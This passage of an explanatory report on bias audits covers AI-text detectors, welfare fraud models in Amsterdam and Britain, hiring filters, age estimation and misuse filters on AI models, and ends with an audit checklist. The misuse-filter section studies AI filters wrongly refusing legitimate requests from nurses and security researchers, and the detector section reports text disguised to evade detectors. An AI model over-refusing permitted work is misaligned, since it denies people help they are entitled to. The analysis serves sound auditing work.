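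The flags on recent originals are harder to interpret. Pangram flagged 26.6% of recent theology abstracts but only 2.1% of chemistry ones. Theologians may use AI more, or the detector may mistake their style for AI writing. The labels don't show which is true, because nobody knows how the authors wrote the abstracts. Testers can avoid the problem by using text from before ChatGPT, but such text becomes less like current writing every year. New essays written under supervision would be a better long-term source.

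Writers can also adapt to a detector. Karr and colleagues ran the AI-written abstracts through Undetectable AI, a program that disguises machine writing, and the commercial detectors then flagged 4% or fewer of them. A student who openly uses AI for polishing is therefore more likely to be accused than one who has AI write the whole essay and then disguises it. A test that leaves out disguised text will make a detector look much more useful than it is.

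Changing the threshold does little to distinguish polishing from cheating. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced Pangram's flags on recent polished abstracts only from 85.1% to 79.8%. How the institution interprets the labels matters more. GPTZero and Pangram can both return a "mixed" verdict, which Epoch AI did not count as detecting AI. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted mixed verdicts and accepted lower confidence. An auditor should count a "mixed" verdict as a flag if the institution acts on it.

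### Writers whose group is unknown

Some autistic writers report that people and detectors mistake their work for AI writing. Chambers and Kelley (2026) tested this in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* by running 59,947 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The difference was statistically significant, even after they allowed for post length and other features.

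Chambers and Kelley had to infer whether a person was autistic from the forum they posted in. This method mislabels some autistic and some non-autistic people, so the true gap may be wider. Forum topics may also affect the results. Because the detector is so old, the figures are weak evidence about current products.

School records are a better source. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) pairs student essays, labelled with race, disability and English-learner status, with AI-written versions. The three researchers work for the company behind Grammarly, a writing assistant. They report that the open detector Desklib had a recall (the share of positives it finds) of 0.77 for English learners and 0.85 for other students. Its precision (the share of its positive results that are right) was 0.97 for English learners and 0.99 for other students.

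These figures are ambiguous because Basu and colleagues describe the positive class as AI text in one place but treat low recall as a sign of false accusations in another. With equal numbers of human and AI essays, the results are easy to calculate under either reading.

| If "positive" means | English learners wrongly accused | Other students wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 23% | 15% |
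| AI-written | about 2.4% | about 0.9% |

English learners do worse either way, but a school might tolerate the second set of rates and would surely reject the first.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications deserved investigation. It used 15 facts about each applicant, none of them gender or ethnicity, and flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56. An investigator could then ask for bank statements or visit the person's home. The best account is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which gives these results for the first version:

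| | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not needing investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the rates in the second row, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch citizens were about 1.3 times as likely as Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged. For the wrongful block rate, in the third row, the ratio is 1.7. The two rows imply that officials considered 60% of non-Dutch applications worth investigating, compared with 47% of Dutch ones. That leaves a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants counted as innocent, so the same number of wrongful flags produces a higher wrongful block rate.

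Those labels came from officials, whose judgement the city admitted was subjective. Prejudiced labels can make a biased model look fair, and the effect grows with the prejudice. Suppose the model flags 200 innocent people in a group of 1,000, and prejudiced investigators wrongly confirm 50 of the flags. The auditor then counts only 150 wrongful flags, and the group appears to contain 50 more offenders than it does. More labels from the same investigators would not help, so the auditor needs a random sample of flagged and unflagged applications that two reviewers judge separately, without knowing the applicant's nationality or the model's score.

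The city tried to remove the bias by weighting training cases according to whether the applicant had a Western nationality. In tests, the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished, but the gap between full-time parents and others grew. The city then used the model on all new applications from June to August 2023. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations without finding problems at a higher rate, and the city shelved it that November.

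Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, because more than half the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while officials had normally flagged about 7% of recipients. If a model flags 50% of the people who need investigating and 30% of those who don't, 62% of its flags are correct at a base rate of 50%, but only 11% are correct at a base rate of 7%. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of needless investigations, but the low threshold would not explain why the bias changed direction. Three months of applications may also be too few to measure the new gaps well.

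Amsterdam was unusually open. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself and returned error counts for eight demographic splits, before and after the correction. Lighthouse Reports had to trust those results, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier ones. This was still far better than what Lighthouse Reports found elsewhere. Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

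### Britain's benefit advances model

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to pick out suspicious requests for advances, which are early payments of the benefit Universal Credit. A member of staff then approves or declines each request. Using requests from April 2024 to March 2025, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares how often the model referred each group's requests to staff and how often staff declined the referred requests.

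| Group | Compared with | Referral rate ratio | Ratio of referrals declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP considers the results good when both ratios point the same way. It acknowledged the mismatch for older claimants and non-UK nationals and promised to retrain the model, but still found "minimal concerns" of discrimination.

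That conclusion seems too generous. Staff declined about the same share of referrals for UK and non-UK nationals, so the model's referrals were equally reliable for both. But the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, so they faced at least 2.27 times as many mistaken referrals per request. The gap is wider for people aged 55 to 65. If half the comparison group's referrals were mistaken, then 71% of the older group's were, and the older group faced about four times as many mistaken referrals per request.

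The median delay for requests that staff went on to approve was one day, which is DWP's best evidence that a mistaken referral does little harm. A day may matter to someone with no money for food, but it is much less serious than a refusal. The median leaves out honest people whom staff wrongly declined, and DWP cannot detect them in its analysis because it counts those refusals as correct referrals.

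Other operators should copy one of DWP's safeguards. The department mixes high-risk requests with a random sample of low-risk ones. Staff see no risk score and don't know that the model sent the case, so they can't simply defer to the software. The random sample also lets DWP look for fraud that the model missed.

DWP reports that the model finds fraud 2.9 times as well as this control sample, but its description of the sample is unclear. It says the sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that meant half of each, the ratio could not exceed two, because the high-risk half alone would give the sample at least half the model's success rate. The sample presumably reflects the real mix of requests instead. DWP could remove the doubt by publishing both fraud rates rather than only their ratio.

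The share of requests that are fraudulent is also uncertain. Schofield (2025), the department's top official, says in a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure it. The department estimates that fraud and error on advances cost between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25, or up to 7.5% of the £0.8 billion paid. Over three years, staff rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged.

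Age was the only legally protected trait that DWP could analyse. Claimants can answer optional questions about traits such as ethnicity, but fewer than 70% of those referred did so, and DWP considers data below that response rate too unreliable. This rule is sensible, but it means nobody can tell from this analysis whether the model treats ethnic groups differently. A survey of a random sample of claimants, with repeated follow-up, could provide the missing data.

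Outsiders can't check much about DWP's model for Universal Credit advances. DWP withholds the version number in its public record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. According to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, DWP also went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, discussed classified information with DWP but could not publish the details (IMA, 2026).

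Getting answers is even harder when software and staff share decisions. In October 2026, a member of Parliament asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and for the referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. The department replied that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" and gave no rates (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The next month, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported a trial of another model, again with staff making every decision. An auditor should track what happens to claimants from the first score to the final payment and count mistakes by both software and staff.

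### Hiring filters

DWP uses the "four-fifths rule" from US hiring guidelines to judge whether a gap is large enough to matter. A gap is considered too small to be notable if the ratio is between 0.80 and 1.25. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to audit AI screening tools for bias, and these audits also compare how often each group is selected.

A hiring filter can select applicants from two groups at the same rate but wrongly block capable people in one group more often. In a hypothetical example, each group has 1,000 applicants, 400 of whom could do the job. The filter selects 300 from each group, so the ratio of selection rates is 1.0. But 280 of those selected from the first group are capable, compared with 160 from the second. The filter has therefore wrongly blocked 30% of capable people in the first group and 60% in the second.

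It is hard to know which applicants were capable. An employer sees how well people perform only if it hires them, and performance ratings may reflect a manager's prejudice. A filter trained on past hires has the same weakness as a welfare model trained on past investigations.

An auditor can test a hiring filter by sending it pairs of CVs that are identical except for a detail such as the applicant's name. Neither CV in a pair deserves a better result, so the auditor doesn't need to know whether the applicant could do the job. This test won't detect a penalty for something more common in one group, such as a career break. To detect one, the employer could interview a random sample of rejected applicants alongside the selected ones, without telling interviewers which is which.

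Many CV filters rank applicants and keep, say, the top 50. The threshold then depends on who else applies, so a person who passes easily one month may fail the next. The auditor should record the lowest passing score and the number of applicants for each vacancy. Applicants will also change their CVs when they learn which words raise their scores, so old audit results may no longer be accurate.

### Age predicted from account behaviour

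A chatbot or video site can estimate a user's age from what they watch, what they ask and when they are online. A birth date still shows whether the estimate is right, but the estimate depends on the account's history, which usually only the platform holds. Volunteers with new accounts have no history, so testing with them doesn't work. Adults and teenagers with long-standing accounts would have to let the platform estimate their ages, while an independent tester checked their birth dates.

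The platform's verified users may be a misleading sample. Suppose the software wrongly restricts 30,000 of a million adults, or 3%. Of those 30,000, 10,000 then prove their age. Another 10,000 adults, who were not restricted, had already proved theirs for other reasons. Among the 20,000 verified adults, the wrongful restriction rate is 50%. Excluding everyone who verified after a restriction would lower it to zero.

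A shared account may have no single correct age. If a mother and her son share one, the platform could be right about either person's age and still restrict the wrong person. An auditor should report shared accounts separately and also examine results for adults whose work or family life involves children's material, such as teachers. Teenagers may learn which activities reveal their age and avoid them, so tests need to include accounts whose owners know how the system works.

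### Misuse filters on AI models

Developers of AI models use filters to refuse dangerous requests and sometimes to restrict the accounts that send them. These filters might wrongly block a nurse asking about overdoses or a security researcher examining malicious code. Whether a block is wrong depends on what the user intends, but a nurse and a poisoner could send the same question, and a filter that read only the question could not tell them apart.

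Misuse is probably rare, so most of the requests that a misuse filter refuses may be legitimate, as with false alerts from a street watchlist. If 100 of a million requests are attempts at misuse, a filter that blocks 90 of those attempts and 0.5% of the legitimate requests will wrongly refuse about 5,000 requests.

The average can also hide a high rate of wrongful refusals for one profession. If security researchers send 10,000 of those requests and the filter refuses 10% of them, they account for 1,000 of the 5,000 wrongful blocks, while everyone else's rate is about 0.4%. An auditor should therefore report the refusal rate for legitimate requests by profession, as well as by language and dialect.

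To measure error rates by profession, a tester can collect real questions from people in each profession and have several experts judge which deserve an answer, recording how often the experts disagree. To compare languages and dialects, native speakers can write versions of the same harmless requests. The tester can also add a stated profession to a request to see whether the result changes. But a filter that accepted every claim to be a nurse would be easy to fool.

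Tests of AI-text detectors give some indirect reason to compare error rates across dialects. In Basu and colleagues' data, the detector Desklib did worse on African American English and Singaporean English than on standard American English, whichever class counts as positive. If AI text is the positive class, Desklib wrongly flagged about 33% of human posts in each of those two dialects, compared with 12% in standard American English. The posts came from different collections, so differences in topic or length may explain some of the gap.

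Poor coverage of a language can instead lead to more wrongful passes. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, an open detector detected 36% of machine-written text in languages other than English, while Pangram detected 71% of the same texts. A misuse filter with a similar weakness would refuse fewer honest users in those languages but also let more dangerous requests through.

Outsiders can test refusals by sending requests, but they can't see how a provider restricts accounts over time. A tester who sends many borderline questions may also lose access. Providers could solve this by giving testers protected accounts that use the same filter version as the public.

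### An audit checklist

In the last column, "unchanged" means the step works as it does for faces, "adapt" means it needs a different method, and "can fail" means no reliable method may exist for some systems.

| Step | What to record | What would invalidate it | Outside face analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the harms | Everyone an error can reach, how long it lasts and how they can undo it | Counting only the person assessed | Unchanged |
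| 2. Establish the truth | Where each label came from and who decided it | Labels that repeat past enforcement or the system's own flags | Can fail: welfare, hiring, misuse |
| 3. Define the groups | Number of people in each group and how the tester learned their group | Guessing groups from the material under test; low response rates | Adapt |
| 4. Build the test set | Source, date and conditions of every case | Cases unlike those in service | Adapt; a shared set fails for account behaviour |
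| 5. Fix the operating setting | Version, threshold and treatment of "mixed" or missing results | An update, or a threshold from another product or base rate | Unchanged |
| 6. Count both errors | Wrongful blocks and wrongful passes, by group | Reporting only accuracy, selection rates or flagged cases | Unchanged if step 2 succeeds |
| 7. State the uncertainty | People, attempts and intervals, with an upper limit for zero errors | Treating repeated attempts as separate people | Unchanged |
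| 8. Estimate the people affected | Base rate from a random sample, and number of people exposed | A base rate taken from flagged cases | Adapt; can fail if intent is unknowable |
| 9. Test evasion | Error rates when people try to beat the system | Testing only people who don't know how it works | Adapt |
| 10. Include staff and fallback checks | Final refusals and delays; staff decisions made without seeing the score | Treating staff agreement as proof | Adapt |
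| 11. Check the live system | Results for known test cases and a random sample of those passed | Relying on complaints and appeals | Adapt; newly made test accounts fail for account behaviour |
| 12. Publish and repeat | Group error rates, version, test date and testers' access | Secret results, or results for a version no longer in use | Unchanged |
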